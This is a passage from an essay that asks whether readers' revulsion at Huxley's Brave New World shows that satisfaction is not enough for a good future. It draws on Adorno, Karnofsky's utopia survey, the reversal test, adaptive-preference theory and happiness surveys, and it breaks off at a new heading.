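Anyone who believes that has a reason to dislike a society that gives everybody pleasure, however good the pleasures are. Likewise, a reader who laughs at the feelies may be sharing Huxley's dislike of the cinema audiences of 1931, which has little to do with whether satisfaction is enough for a good future.

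Huxley could still be right whatever his motives, since a snob can correctly judge a film to be stupid. But his motives are a reason to ask whether readers would react differently if the pastimes were changed. Suppose the Londoners spent their evenings playing string quartets, and loved them because a loudspeaker had told them to every night for twelve years. Readers who still minded would be objecting to how the state forms people's wants, while those who no longer minded would have been objecting to bad taste.

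### The outsider and the choice between two bad lives

In most of these stories, a misfit or a newcomer judges the society. Forster uses Kuno, Bradbury uses Clarisse, and Huxley uses the Savage, who knows Shakespeare and is as shocked as the reader. In his 1946 foreword to *Brave New World*, Huxley admitted that, for dramatic effect, he had often let the Savage speak more rationally than his upbringing would warrant, even given his knowledge of Shakespeare. Some of the force of the Savage's case against Mond therefore comes from Huxley's own reasoning rather than from anything the character could have learned.

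But Huxley did not write the debate entirely in the Savage's favor. Farrell reports that Huxley made the Savage more neurotic as he revised the manuscript. Huxley also gave Mond many of the best lines. A writer who only wanted readers to hate the World State would have given it a saner critic. Readers who side with the Savage do so even though he whips himself and calls Lenina a strumpet.

The foreword is mainly about the Savage's choice between London and the reservation. In 1931 Huxley found it amusing, and quite possibly true, that people have free will only to choose between insanity and lunacy. By 1946 he thought sanity was rare but achievable. He said that if he rewrote the book, he would add a community of exiles and refugees from the World State living inside the reservation. It would have a decentralised economy and cooperative politics, and its members would use technology without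 letting it reshape them. They would judge every action first by whether it helped people towards their "Final End" (knowledge of the divine), and only then by how much happiness it produced.

Leaving this community out should, if anything, make London look better, because the only alternative is a harsh life among people who reject the Savage. But it may mislead readers into believing that people have to give up love, art and truth to be comfortable, and give up comfort to get them back. Someone who believes this will see every pleasure in London as depending on the loss of Shakespeare, and may start to distrust pleasure itself. The sufficiency claim doesn't require this trade-off, because its defenders hold only that satisfaction would be enough if the other things were missing, and they can be happy for people to have those things too.

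Farrell prefers the novel as it stands. He thinks its impasse does more justice to the issues than Huxley's cooperative community could have, because Huxley was torn between administered happiness and human dignity. He may be right about the novel as literature, but the fact that it offers only two ways to live doesn't show that there are no others.

Theodor Adorno, a German philosopher who had been an exile in the United States, attacked the same choice in "Aldous Huxley and Utopia", an essay collected in *Prisms* (1955). He objects that Huxley treats happiness and the higher values of culture as mutually exclusive. In his view, Huxley shows that one kind of happiness is worthless by the standards of traditional culture, then writes as though this were true of all happiness. Adorno thinks people can see that the feelies are fatuous without remembering Shakespeare, because the films are bad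 on their own terms. When the Savage dislikes one of them, Lenina asks why he went out of his way to spoil things. Adorno takes her irritation as a sign of insecurity, a suspicion that what she has is not happiness even by its own definition.

Adorno also explains why the residents look so ridiculous. He argues that no writer can work out what people would be like after so great a change, so Huxley drew a caricature of the people of his own day, "seen through inverted binoculars". On this account, readers who recoil are reacting to an exaggerated version of 1930s American consumers. But Adorno thinks the caricature fails with Lenina. Huxley meant her attempt to seduce the Savage to be chilling, yet Adorno finds her highly seductive. He says the World State would "lose its horror" if she stood for the whole of it, because she is so at one with its conventions that they no longer do her violence.

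This is one man's response to one character, and her looks may have had as much to do with it as her contentment. It is also hard to reconcile with his own remark that she seems insecure. Adorno doesn't defend the claim that satisfaction is enough for a good future, either. He says that when a society implants needs in people and then satisfies them, the resulting happiness is truly bad. He expects people's needs to change completely once scarcity and domination are gone. But he thinks it presumptuous to describe such a future in detail, so readers cannot check how they would react to it. His criticism of Huxley still holds. A reader can reject life in the World State without preferring culture to happiness, since its people may be getting too little of both.

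Authors can also turn readers against a society by destroying it. Forster and Bradbury both do this (the table of the five stories gives the endings), and readers of Forster's scene of a tunnel full of dying people will blame the Machine for their deaths as well as for their way of life. This cannot explain the reaction to *Brave New World*, because Huxley's World State is still working smoothly at the end.

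### Would any happy society sound bad?

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suspects that the problem extends well beyond Huxley's satire. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, he argues that ideal societies sound dull, homogeneous and alien whenever someone describes them in detail, even if they would be good places to live.

Descriptions of utopia sound dull because people get much of their satisfaction from challenges, and many of their friendships and jokes from some sort of conflict, but utopian writers tend to leave conflict out. They sound homogeneous because a writer can describe only a few ways of life, and a life that would suit some people seems oppressive when readers imagine everybody living it. They sound alien because readers value many things about their own lives that they could not easily list, so any imagined world seems to be missing something.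 Karnofsky thinks a description of the present day could have sounded like a horrible dystopia to most people a thousand years ago.

He gives the example of his own reaction to a summary of *Walden Two*. Nearly every sentence of the summary describes something he would consider an improvement, such as a four-hour working day and plenty of time for music and tennis, but he finds himself picturing fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain. He therefore doubts that Huxley did anything very clever in making a utopia look like a dystopia, and suggests that this may be "the kind of transmutation that writes itself".

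Karnofsky also collected descriptions of utopias from existing books, added some of his own, and surveyed several hundred people recruited online about the most appealing ones. None averaged as high as 4 out of 5. The best-scoring description emphasised the freedom to do whatever you want if you do not interfere with anyone else's life. It also said that everyone can afford whatever they want and feels happy and fulfilled, with strong friendships. A shorter version that did not mention happiness, wealth or fulfilment came third, so the freedom probably had some appeal of its own. Karnofsky had not expected this, since most respondents were on the political left. A description he had written around government did very badly.

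People agreed much more readily about single improvements. Karnofsky reports in *Visualizing Utopia* that "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and the absence of discrimination by race or gender each scored 4.5 or higher, more than any whole ideal society scored.

The survey only partly supports his claim. An average just below 4 is lukewarm approval, far from the disgust Russell felt. Respondents were judging short descriptions, several of which Karnofsky wrote himself, so a low score may reflect only poor wording. Since the winning description promised freedom, wealth, friendship and happiness together, its score cannot show which of them respondents cared about.

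His explanation also fits *Walden Two* better than *Brave New World*. Skinner's community may seem uniform only because he had limited space to describe it, whereas the World State's rulers deliberately create uniformity by manufacturing identical twins by the dozen and teaching everyone the same opinions. A reader who dislikes this uniformity has understood the story. Dullness is different, because a place can be dull to read about but pleasant to live in. Dislike of the society's alien quality overlaps with status quo bias, the tendency to prefer what one already has.

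Readers seem to like Pala and the Culture a good deal better than the World State, which they would not if every detailed utopia sounded equally bad. Karnofsky thinks Banks's Culture novels succeed because most of the action involves hostile civilisations outside the Culture, which supply the missing conflict. That would partly explain why readers like the Culture, but not why they like Pala, since nearly all of the action in *Island* takes place there. The difficulty of describing a good society probably accounts for some coolness towards all three societies, but not for the particular hostility towards the World State.

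Karnofsky also notes that many people now treat sex about as casually as Huxley's characters do, and he thinks the change has done more good than harm. It came gradually, and people who want to be monogamous still can be. Since casual sex has proved tolerable as an option, some of Huxley's readers may have been recoiling from the compulsion more than from the behaviour.

### How far can an author steer a reader's judgement?

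Experimental evidence suggests that a dystopian story can change what people think is right. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) ran three experiments with 272 adults and more than 700 people of college age. They randomly assigned some participants to read a passage from *The Hunger Games* and watch scenes from the film, and others to a control group that saw nothing. In the first experiment, another group got *Divergent* instead. Both stories are about young people who rebel against a cruel government. Participants then rated how justified various actions against an unjust government are, from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

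Across the three experiments, the *Hunger Games* groups rated armed rebellion 27 on average, compared with 20 in the control groups, and violent protest 27, compared with 21. Ratings of civil disobedience, which most people already accepted, did not change. In the second experiment, violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films had no significant effect, so the violence alone was probably not responsible. In the third, one group read and watched real news about protests in Thailand. Jones and Paris say in an article for Good Authority that these reports had little effect.

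Some of the results are weaker than this summary suggests. In the third experiment, ratings for armed rebellion and violent protest were only five points higher in the *Hunger Games* group than in the control group. Neither difference was statistically significant, even though Jones and Paris used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to detect a change in the expected direction. The stories also did not reduce people's trust in politicians, although many critics of dark fiction assume they would.

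Nobody in these stories resembles Lenina. The experiments show how people react when they watch a government hurt its subjects, but not whether a mocking description of happy people would make readers think happiness is less valuable. They make it plausible that fiction can shift a moral judgement by a few points, though moving a reader from approval to horror would take a much larger effect.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance* describes the trouble readers have in accepting certain claims in a story, especially moral ones. In an example by the philosopher Brian Weatherson, a couple stand arguing in the fast lane of a motorway, and a driver called Craig shoots them both for holding up traffic. The narrator concludes that Craig did the right thing. Readers accept the quarrel, the traffic jam and the shooting because the author says so, but they do not accept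 the narrator's conclusion. Tamar Gendler says that they treat it as merely the narrator's opinion.

Philosophers disagree about why readers resist when a story presents a wrong act as right. Kendall Walton thinks readers are unable to imagine the act being right, because whether an act is wrong depends on the other facts, and the author has left those facts unchanged. Gendler (2000), in *The Puzzle of Imaginative Resistance*, thinks they are mainly unwilling. Either way, an author cannot make an act right just by declaring it so. Huxley could have praised the stunting of Epsilons on every page, and most readers would still have condemned it. Wells and Skinner did praise their societies, and some readers condemned those too. Readers bring their own standards, so the author's tone cannot fully explain their judgments.

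Authors do control which facts readers know and think about. But readers who resist a story's moral claims can also come to doubt its factual ones. Skinner presents the members of *Walden Two* as content, but Karnofsky found this hard to believe and pictured them with fake smiles. A reader of *Brave New World* who similarly decides that the Epsilons must be miserable underneath is judging a world with hidden misery, so that judgement is not evidence about a world where everyone is satisfied.

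The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky raises a different worry in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), where he objects to starting from films such as *The Terminator* when discussing the real future. Authors invent and select events to make a good story, so those events are not a fair sample of real ones. Readers make this mistake if they conclude from Forster that comfortable societies collapse. Mond's Cyprus experiment needs the same caution, because Huxley invented the war among the Alphas.

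The warning applies less well to judgements of value, because someone who says that a world like Lenina's would be bad is not predicting that it will exist. Several philosophers defend fiction on roughly these grounds. Noël Carroll, in "The Wheel of Virtue" (2002), points out that philosophers constantly use invented cases to get people to examine ideas they already have, so novels can hardly be faulted for doing the same. Catherine Elgin, in "Fiction as Thought Experiment" (2014), compares a novelist to a scientist who sets some factors aside in a laboratory to see others more clearly. David Davies suggests that a reader's response to a story may draw on knowledge that the reader could not put into words. If so, revulsion at Lenina's life might reflect knowledge of this kind.

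These arguments show that invented stories can teach people something about value. But Huxley's novel is a very poorly controlled thought experiment. Scientists isolate the effect of one factor by holding the others steady, whereas Huxley changed dozens of things at once. The obvious remedy is a thought experiment that changes fewer things at once.

### Taking the other wrongs out of the World State

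The steps below start from Huxley's London. Each change stays in place for all the later steps.

1. Remove the mockery. The narrator uses ordinary words, and people spend their evenings on music and games that an educated reader respects. This should reduce the contempt that readers feel for the residents. It leaves every serious objection standing, including the electric shocks.
2. Remove the suffering. Nurses condition children gently, the conditioning always works, and there are no unhappy misfits to exile. Everyone really is satisfied now, which was not true in the novel. Readers can still object that the state has stunted the Epsilons.
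3. Remove the castes. Nobody damages an embryo, everyone has ordinary human abilities, and machines do the drudgery. The remaining objections concern the rulers, who came to power through massacres and might one day abuse that power.
4. Remove the crimes and the danger. People set up the system by a free vote, and its rulers are kind and will remain so for ever. No confounding features are left. Readers can now object only to what the residents' lives lack, or to the fact that somebody else decides what they will want.

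Somebody could describe the result like this to a reader who has never heard of Huxley:

> Two billion people live in peace and good health. They do light work that they enjoy, and spend the rest of their time on music, games and friendly company. Nobody falls in love, brings up a child, or writes or discovers anything new. They don't miss these things, because a council shapes what each generation will want. The council has always been kind, and always will be. Everyone is happy throughout a long life.

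This is a much fairer test of the sufficiency claim than the novel is. A reader who thinks this society is not a good future cannot be reacting to the castes, the shocks or Huxley's jokes. Many people who are horrified by *Brave New World* would probably feel something milder here, closer to pity or unease, and a few would want to live there. If so, Huxley's storytelling and his extra wrongs produced much of the original disgust. But the society still lacks love, discovery and control over one's own wants, and anyone who cares about them has the same reason as before to judge it bad.

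Two more changes to the story would help show which absence matters. The first is to give the residents families, serious art and working laboratories. Readers who then call the future good had objected to the absence of one or more of these. Readers who still object must be troubled by the council, and perhaps by the residents' ignorance of it. The second change is to have the council also publish everything it does, so that the residents know how it shaped them and approve anyway. They then lack only self-determination, but their approval is hard to use as evidence because the council shaped that too. Even if every reader liked these versions, that would not support the claim that satisfaction is enough, because the residents have a great deal besides satisfaction.

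Even the plain description is not neutral, because it has three clauses beginning with "nobody" about what is absent, and the residents would never describe their own lives that way. A writer could leave those clauses out, but readers would then imagine the happy people with spouses and books. Karnofsky's respondents may have done something similar with his freedom-centred utopia, which was vague enough for them to keep whatever they liked about their own lives. At best, an experimenter could give different readers different wordings of the same facts. Any change in their verdicts would then be due to the wording, but if most readers judged the society bad even in its warmest version, it would be hard to attribute that judgment to Huxley's storytelling.

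## Is the revulsion a bias, and should the residents' own verdict count?

Even when a fictional society is described neutrally, readers may prefer their own simply because they already live in it. Bostrom and a fellow philosopher, Toby Ord, review the evidence for this status quo bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006). In one experiment, researchers thanked students for filling in a questionnaire by giving each of them, at random, either a mug or a bar of Swiss chocolate, and then let them swap. The gifts were random, so about half the students should have wanted the other one, but some 90% kept what they had.

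Bostrom and Ord admit that the students may have grown fond of their mugs, which would not be a mistake. Fondness is a less convincing explanation for the results of a survey of Californian electricity customers, because few people become attached to an unreliable supply. One group of customers had much more reliable electricity than the other, and researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. In each group, about 60% chose the service they already had, and fewer than 6% chose the service the other group had.

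Readers who compare the World State with their own society may be doing something similar. To them, the end of the family is a loss and the end of cancer is a gain, and people usually give losses more weight than gains of the same size. This could make readers wrongly judge the World State the worse of the two. It casts less doubt on the judgement that the World State isn't good, which requires no comparison, though many readers probably reach it by comparing.

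### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord designed their test for arguments about enhancing human intelligence. Many people think that raising everyone's intelligence would do more harm than good, and most of them would also object to lowering it. People who object to both must believe that the present level is better than the levels just above and below it. That would be a coincidence, because very few of the many possible levels could be better than those on either side. If they can't explain the coincidence, they have reason to suspect status quo bias.

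A reader can apply the same test to the balance between contentment and self-determination:

1. Imagine a small move towards the World State. A kindly agency assigns everyone a job, and people are slightly happier at work than they are now. Suppose the reader thinks this would be bad overall.
2. Imagine a move of the same size the other way. Workers choose their own managers and neighbourhoods run their own schools, and people are slightly more tired and worried than they are now. Would this be good overall?
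3. If not, why is the present balance better than both?

A reader who thinks the second change would be good passes the test. Bostrom and Ord say that Michael Sandel, a critic of genetic enhancement, may similarly pass their version, because he seems to want parents to have less influence over their children's traits than they have now. But to pass, a reader must be willing to make real people less happy to give them control that some of them never asked for. Someone who would vote against the neighbourhood schools because of the meetings is not willing to do that.

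A reader who thinks both changes would be bad has to defend the present balance. One defence is that contentment and self-determination each matter more when people have less of them, so the best balance lies somewhere in the middle. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why a particular country should already have found that balance. A better defence is that people in a fairly free society set much of the balance for themselves. They can start a business if they want more control or take a salaried job if they want less worry, so the present balance partly reflects what people have found suits them. (Bostrom and Ord accept a similar argument about the size of the human heart, which evolution has had plenty of time to adjust.) This defence works less well for political power, because individuals can't choose how much of it to have.

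Risk is another good reason for refusing the first change. People who regret gaining self-determination can vote to hand some of it back, but people who have lost it and no longer want it cannot correct a mistake. A reader can therefore refuse even a small step towards the World State without thinking the present balance ideal. But this reason does not apply if a thought experiment stipulates that the contentment will last and the rulers will stay kind.

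Nebel (2015) argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that favouring the status quo is sometimes fully rational. He relies on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's principle that people have reason to preserve existing valuable things, even when they could replace them with something better. For example, Job's children die in the Bible and God later gives him ten more, but Job still has reason to wish that the first ones had lived. Readers may feel the same way about marriage or the theatre, and think that no amount of pleasure would make up for destroying them.

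Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because other reasons may outweigh the reason to preserve. If Cohen's principle is true, it also gives Fanny and Henry a reason to keep whatever is valuable in Huxley's London. It gives no one a reason to object to a contented society that replaced nothing, such as one on a newly settled planet.

Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that the reversal test is much weaker for large changes, because the best value could easily lie somewhere within a wide range. Readers who dislike both the World State and a world of perfectly self-governing, miserable people have only rejected two extremes. Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise. The test could reveal bias in someone who objects to a slightly more comfortable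 and slightly less free society, but none of the famous stories describes such a small change.

Bostrom and Ord also propose a double reversal test, which takes account of risk and the difficulties of changing over. They imagine that a chemical in the water supply is about to cause everyone mild brain damage, and that people take a permanent gene therapy that raises intelligence just enough to compensate. Many years later the chemical starts to disappear, which will leave people cleverer than they were before the contamination unless someone intervenes. Adding more of the chemical to prevent this would be absurd. But if the increase in intelligence is good, it is hard to see why using the therapy would have been bad had the water never been contaminated.

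A version about contentment could begin with a virus that makes everyone restless, so they enjoy life less and insist more on running things themselves. They vote to take a permanent treatment that restores the old balance. Then the virus dies out, and the treatment is about to leave them more contented and compliant than ever. A reader who would let this happen has a strong reason to approve of the treatment even without the virus, so their original objection to it probably came from bias.

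However, many readers would want to reverse the treatment, and this would not seem absurd in the way that poisoning a reservoir does. Most people think more intelligence is better but that a population can be too compliant. Wanting to reverse the treatment doesn't prove that these readers are unbiased, because someone who was merely attached to the old balance would want the same thing.

### Would a good future shock people too?

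Yudkowsky argues in *Eutopia is Scary* (2009) that even a successful future would shock a visitor from the present. He thinks Benjamin Franklin, if brought into the early twenty-first century, would probably agree that life had improved but would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. Norms have changed a great deal since the sixteenth century, when people set fire to a cat for entertainment. Yudkowsky thinks a good future would make present-day people uncomfortable because it was better, not because every utopia has a hidden flaw.

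Karnofsky noticed something similar when he sketched his own utopias. Those close to the present sounded like clear improvements but were not very inspiring, while the more radical ones sounded more perfect but also scarier. If people recoil from both good and bad futures, their shock is weak evidence of whether a future is good. But Yudkowsky also rejects the opposite inference, that an idea must be right because it shocks people, saying that very few discomforts come from things getting better.

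Yudkowsky tried to invent a better world in which he would feel out of place, by adding every arguably good idea that offended him. One such idea was to abolish textbooks and make it bad manners to discuss science in public, so that nobody spoiled the pleasure of discovery for others. He soon found the world so attractive that he began to wonder whether textbooks should be abolished. This shift may have been a discovery, or he may have talked himself into it. He suspects that picturing one's ideal future in too much detail is unwise.

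Shock at the unfamiliar is a poor guide when it would fade as the reader got used to it and the reader can't name anything that anyone has lost. Shock at the bottled embryos in Huxley's novel may be like this, since most people have got over the alarm that greeted the first test-tube baby in 1978. The complaint that nobody in Huxley's London loves anybody is different, because a reader can make it calmly and getting used to the place would not supply the love. A reader who stopped complaining after ten years there might only have forgotten what love was like.

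A commenter on *utopian hope versus reality*, a LessWrong forum discussion, doubts that unfamiliarity is the whole explanation even in the historical case. The commenter imagines describing modern Western Europe to a nobleman of five hundred years ago, with its hot water, long lives and cheap travel for peasants, and can't think of any change in culture or norms that he would approve of. The nobleman may simply have different values, in which case he is right about what he would lose, including his rank. People today dismiss his reaction because they think he was wrong about the importance of rank. A defender of the World State would have to show that readers are equally wrong about the importance of love or freedom, and calling them unadventurous does not show that.

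### Where might the dislike of easy contentment come from?

A debunking argument tries to undermine a belief by showing that people would hold it whether or not it was true. Someone could try to debunk the revulsion by appealing to evolution, status or the work ethic.

The evolutionary explanation is that ancestors who were content with a week's food probably left fewer descendants than restless ones who stored a surplus. Natural selection would then have made people suspicious of contentment, whether or not it is good for them. Bostrom and Ord point out that evolution does not always select for traits that make people's lives go well.

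The appeal to status starts from the fact that people admire achievements few others can match, so they look down on pleasures anyone can have. Huxley, for example, thought some experiences were precious only because they were rare.

The sociologist Max Weber argued in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1905) that Puritan preachers taught people to regard wasted time as one of the worst sins. Readers who grew up with a secular version of this work ethic may find unearned happiness shameful without knowing why.

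None of these explanations fits the World State very well. The work ethic should make readers admire a society in which even Epsilons work every day and enjoy it. A concern for status can make people despise comfort, but it has also made aristocrats despise work, so it could explain almost any reaction. Evolution should have left people delighted by plentiful food, sex and safety. It explains horror at the abolition of mothers much better, since people who didn't care about their children would have had fewer surviving descendants. Researchers can at least test the work-ethic explanation, which predicts that people in cultures with other ideals should mind easy contentment less.

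Similar doubts apply to the belief that pleasure is good. Sugar and sex feel good, and burns hurt, because such feelings led people's ancestors to act in ways that helped them reproduce. Natural selection would have made people value pleasure whether or not it was good. So someone who dismisses the love of freedom as a product of evolution can't appeal to people's liking for pleasure, which is even more clearly a product of evolution.

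Hedonists can answer that pleasure is an exception because people feel its goodness directly. Carlsmith's objection to Pearce applies here, since feeling a pleasure may not reveal anything about its value. Even if a pleasant feeling does show that pleasure is good, it could hardly show that nothing else is needed, as the sufficiency claim requires.

The origin of a belief also doesn't settle whether there are good reasons for it. Nebel says that if a country drives on the left because of an arbitrary choice long ago, it would be a fallacy to conclude from this alone that nobody has a reason to drive on the left there today. A successful debunking argument would at most remove a reason to reject the sufficiency claim, without giving anybody a reason to accept it.

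### Does the residents' approval count?

The residents recoil from the reader's way of life too. When Mond describes the old family home to the students in *Brave New World*, one boy is nearly sick. On the reservation, Lenina blushes and turns away when she sees two women breastfeeding, which she considers the most indecent thing she has ever seen. If readers' disgust at the hatchery is evidence about how people should live, it seems her disgust at breastfeeding should be evidence too.

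The usual reply is that the residents have adaptive preferences, meaning they have adjusted their wants to what they are allowed or able to have. The social theorist Jon Elster discussed such preferences in *Sour grapes*, a chapter of his 1983 book of the same name. The title refers to the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. A utilitarian who counts only the satisfaction of wants has to say that the fox loses nothing if someone keeps him away from the grapes. But he stopped wanting them only because he thought he couldn't have them, so his opinion is a poor justification for keeping them from him.

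Elster also argues in *Sour Grapes* that if people's wants adapt without limit, whatever anyone does will satisfy them, so the aim of satisfying wants gives no guidance. Huxley's Controllers are nearly in this situation. They can make people who are happy standing on their heads, so the residents' satisfaction doesn't show that the Controllers chose well.

The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty and oppression. Nebel quotes two of his examples, "the hopeless beggar" and "the dominated housewife", who cope with their situations by learning to want less. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and lacked reliable clean water. They felt no anger about their conditions until a government programme taught them that these were unhealthy. According to LibreTexts'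 *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, cases like these are a common reason for rejecting the view that well-being consists of happiness.

The villagers are less like Lenina than like the people in *The Machine Stops*, who complain about the stinking bathwater and then stop noticing it. Lenina had no wish for a family to give up, because the state ensured that she never wanted one. She is also well fed and healthy. Someone who thinks satisfaction is all that matters can say the villagers were doing badly by that standard, because hunger makes people feel weak and ill even when they don't protest. They can't say this about Lenina on a good day, so they have to defend her life as it is.

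*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021) notes that philosophers disagree about what is wrong with adapting one's wants. Adapting them is often sensible. Nebel reports Nussbaum's example of a short child who hopes to become the best basketball player in the world and would do well to want something else. *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (Dorsey 2018) concludes that if the standard examples are troubling, it can't be because the preferences are adaptive.

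Nebel offers another explanation. He thinks that domination itself gives the housewife reasons not to want it, so preferring it would be irrational however she came to that preference. He may well be right, but using this argument against the sufficiency claim would be circular, because it assumes that domination is bad even for someone satisfied with it.

Bruckner argues in *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and that a person's own appraisal of her preferences distinguishes these from the rest. Lenina would presumably approve of hers, but her appraisal could change. Terlazzo argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2018) that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from the standpoint of one time in her life and bad from the standpoint of another. Lenina's contentment might serve her well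 now, but she might regret it after ten years on one of Mond's islands.

### Mill's judges

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed deciding which of two pleasures is better by asking people who have experienced both and are equally able to appreciate and enjoy both. If all or almost all of them clearly preferred one, and not because they felt morally obliged to, he would count that one as better, even if it brought more discontent. Mill thought such judges would rather be a dissatisfied Socrates than a satisfied fool, and that a fool who disagrees knows only his own side.

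Mond seems well qualified to judge under Mill's test, because he has been a physicist, reads forbidden books and still defends the World State. But he has never had a family, and he knows the State's comforts only as one of its rulers. Although he kept Shakespeare for himself, he gave up science for the sake of other people's happiness, which is a moral reason of the kind Mill's test excludes.

Linda has lived for years in both London and the reservation, and she is sure London is better. But on the reservation the other women beat her for sleeping with their husbands, and nobody had ever taught her to cook, mend clothes or look after a child. The only thing she could enjoy there was her son, John. She tells Lenina that he was a great comfort to her, which no properly conditioned Beta should be able to say about a son. Back in London she takes so much soma that she hardly notices him.

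The Savage rejects London after a short stay as a celebrity. He can't enjoy its pleasures because he learned from Shakespeare and life on the reservation to find them degrading. He is therefore no better placed to judge London than Linda is to judge the reservation. He has also never known a free and comfortable society like the ones many readers live in.

Kuno's upbringing should make him prefer the Machine, so his verdict against it is more credible. But he spends less than a day on the surface and never has to find food there or get through a winter, so he is not a reliable judge of what living there would be like.

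Two of the four choose the managed society and two reject it, which is nowhere near the agreement Mill requires, and their authors decided what each of them would say. Perhaps no real person could be equally capable of enjoying both lives either, because an upbringing that prepares someone to enjoy one may make them unable to enjoy the other. Mill compared the capacity for higher pleasures to a tender plant that is easily killed. That may explain why some people who have known both lives settle for comfort, but it also gives him an excuse to disqualify any judge who disagrees with him.

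Even unanimous judges would only rank the two lives. If they all preferred the freer one, the contented one might still be good.

### Readers have had their own conditioning

Parents, schools and advertisers shape readers too, as Russell pointed out, and children have little say in this. If conditioning is a reason to ignore Lenina's approval, it seems to be a reason to ignore the reader's revulsion as well. Anyone who gives the reader more weight than Lenina has to find a relevant difference between them.

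Readers can learn about other societies and sometimes move to one, while Lenina can do neither. This difference is large but still one of degree, since most readers know other ways of life only by report. Access to alternatives also doesn't guarantee a particular verdict, since Mond has read the banned books and still defends the World State.

Readers can also safely praise or condemn the World State, whereas residents who dissent are exiled. Approval is stronger evidence when people could safely withhold it, so readers' condemnation is more informative than the residents' praise.

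A third possible difference is whether people still approve after learning what caused their approval. The villagers stopped accepting their conditions after a lesson about health. Lenina still approves of hers, although she remembers waking in the dormitory as a little girl and hearing the whispering. Many readers would likewise go on loving liberty after learning that they were taught to at school. On this test, then, Lenina does about as well as the reader.

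She may pass the test too easily, because the conditioning also gave her the standards she judges it by. In a fairer version, she would learn to question what she hears before anyone explained the whispering to her. But by then she would no longer be a typical resident, and might be as restless as Helmholtz.

Sleep-teaching might have made Lenina just as pleased to live in a cellar or die at thirty, so her approval is very weak evidence about whether her world is good. Readers' revulsion depends more on what that world is like, and would probably soften if the castes disappeared. Their revulsion is therefore better evidence about the World State than her approval, though given the biases it may still not be strong evidence.

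Someone who accepts the sufficiency claim can agree with all of this. On that view, Lenina's approval need not be reliable evidence that her life is good, because approval, pleasure and calm make it good however she came to have them. A headache is just as bad if a drug caused it, and a good mood may likewise be just as good. But the comparison suits pleasure and calm better than it suits approval, because approval involves an opinion about her life, which, unlike a headache, can be mistaken.

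## What do surveys and experiments show about happiness without freedom or truth?

Readers' revulsion and Lenina's approval both concern a world that Huxley made up. Researchers have also asked many thousands of people how much happiness they want and what they would give it up for. The participants didn't have to imagine Huxley's world, so its castes and his satire can't explain their answers.

Some of the studies ask people what they would choose for themselves, some ask them to judge another person's life, and some ask what they want for a whole country. The answers can differ. A father who takes a dull job to pay for his daughter's treatment chooses to be less happy for her sake, but he may still believe that a satisfied life is a life that goes well. His choice is therefore poor evidence against the first half of the sufficiency claim, that a person who is and stays satisfied has a good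 life. Judgements about somebody else's life test that half more directly. Testing the second half, that a future in which everyone is satisfied is a good future, requires judgements about whole societies, where people can also consider fairness and how rulers treat their subjects.

### Choosing what one expects to be less happy with

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, asked Americans which of two options would make them happier and which they would take. For example, one choice was between two jobs that differed only in hours and pay. The first paid $80,000 a year and left time for seven and a half hours' sleep, while the second paid $140,000 but had unusual hours that allowed only about six. The 2,699 respondents were patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a nationally representative telephone sample of 1,000 adults, and students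 at Cornell University. In 83% of cases, on average, people said they would take the option they expected to make them happier.

The exceptions mostly ran in one direction. Among students who expected the two jobs to differ in happiness, 23% thought they would be happier with more sleep but would take the money, and only 1% did the opposite. The gap was widest in the choice between following their interests and a more practical career. 35% expected to be happier following their interests but chose the practical career, against 3% the other way round. As a check, the researchers offered a choice between an apple and an orange, and only 5% of answers conflicted, so carelessness can't explain most of the conflicts in the other choices.

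The students also compared the options on eleven other things, including purpose, status and control over their lives. Expected happiness alone accounted for 38% of the variation in their choices, and the eleven others together accounted for 21%. Adding the eleven to happiness raised the figure only to 41%. Control over one's life had an independent influence about a sixth as strong as that of happiness, and sense of purpose had slightly more influence than control.

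This is only slight evidence that people want control for its own sake. In all seven choices that involved money, people favoured the money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness, so many of those who passed up happiness did so for better pay. The choices were also hypothetical, and none involved losing much freedom. Asking the same person both questions may have exaggerated the gap between choice and expected happiness. When different people answered each question, the average gap fell from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4.

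The wording of the question also mattered. In the Denver sample, answers conflicted 17% of the time when the question was about happiness, but 11% when it was about satisfaction with life. When people assess their lives as a whole, they probably count some things that a question about feelings leaves out. This helps defenders of the sufficiency claim a little, since satisfaction includes approval of one's life as well as pleasure.

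A much larger survey supports the view that people care a great deal about happiness. Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017), in *Would you choose to be happy?*, asked nearly 13,000 people in the UK and the US to trade off happiness against income, physical health, family, career success and education. On average, respondents preferred every kind of happiness to everything else on the list except health. They also preferred feeling good to being satisfied with their lives or finding them worthwhile. These answers count against Russell's first explanation of his disgust, that people value happiness less than they suppose. But neither freedom nor truth was on the list, so someone who would refuse soma could have given the same answers as someone who would take it. The World State also keeps its people healthy, and health was the only item respondents ranked above happiness.

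People's answers partly reflect what they already have. In *Better the devil you know*, Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021) asked 4,000 people in the same two countries to trade happiness against physical health. Happier people more often chose the happy life, and healthier people the healthy one. This may be status quo bias, which the reversal test is designed to detect, or people may be better judges of a good they have enjoyed. People are also much more willing to keep a simulated life they are told they already have than to enter Nozick's experience machine. Buscicchi (2021) discusses this pattern as status quo bias in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*.

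### What parents would give up

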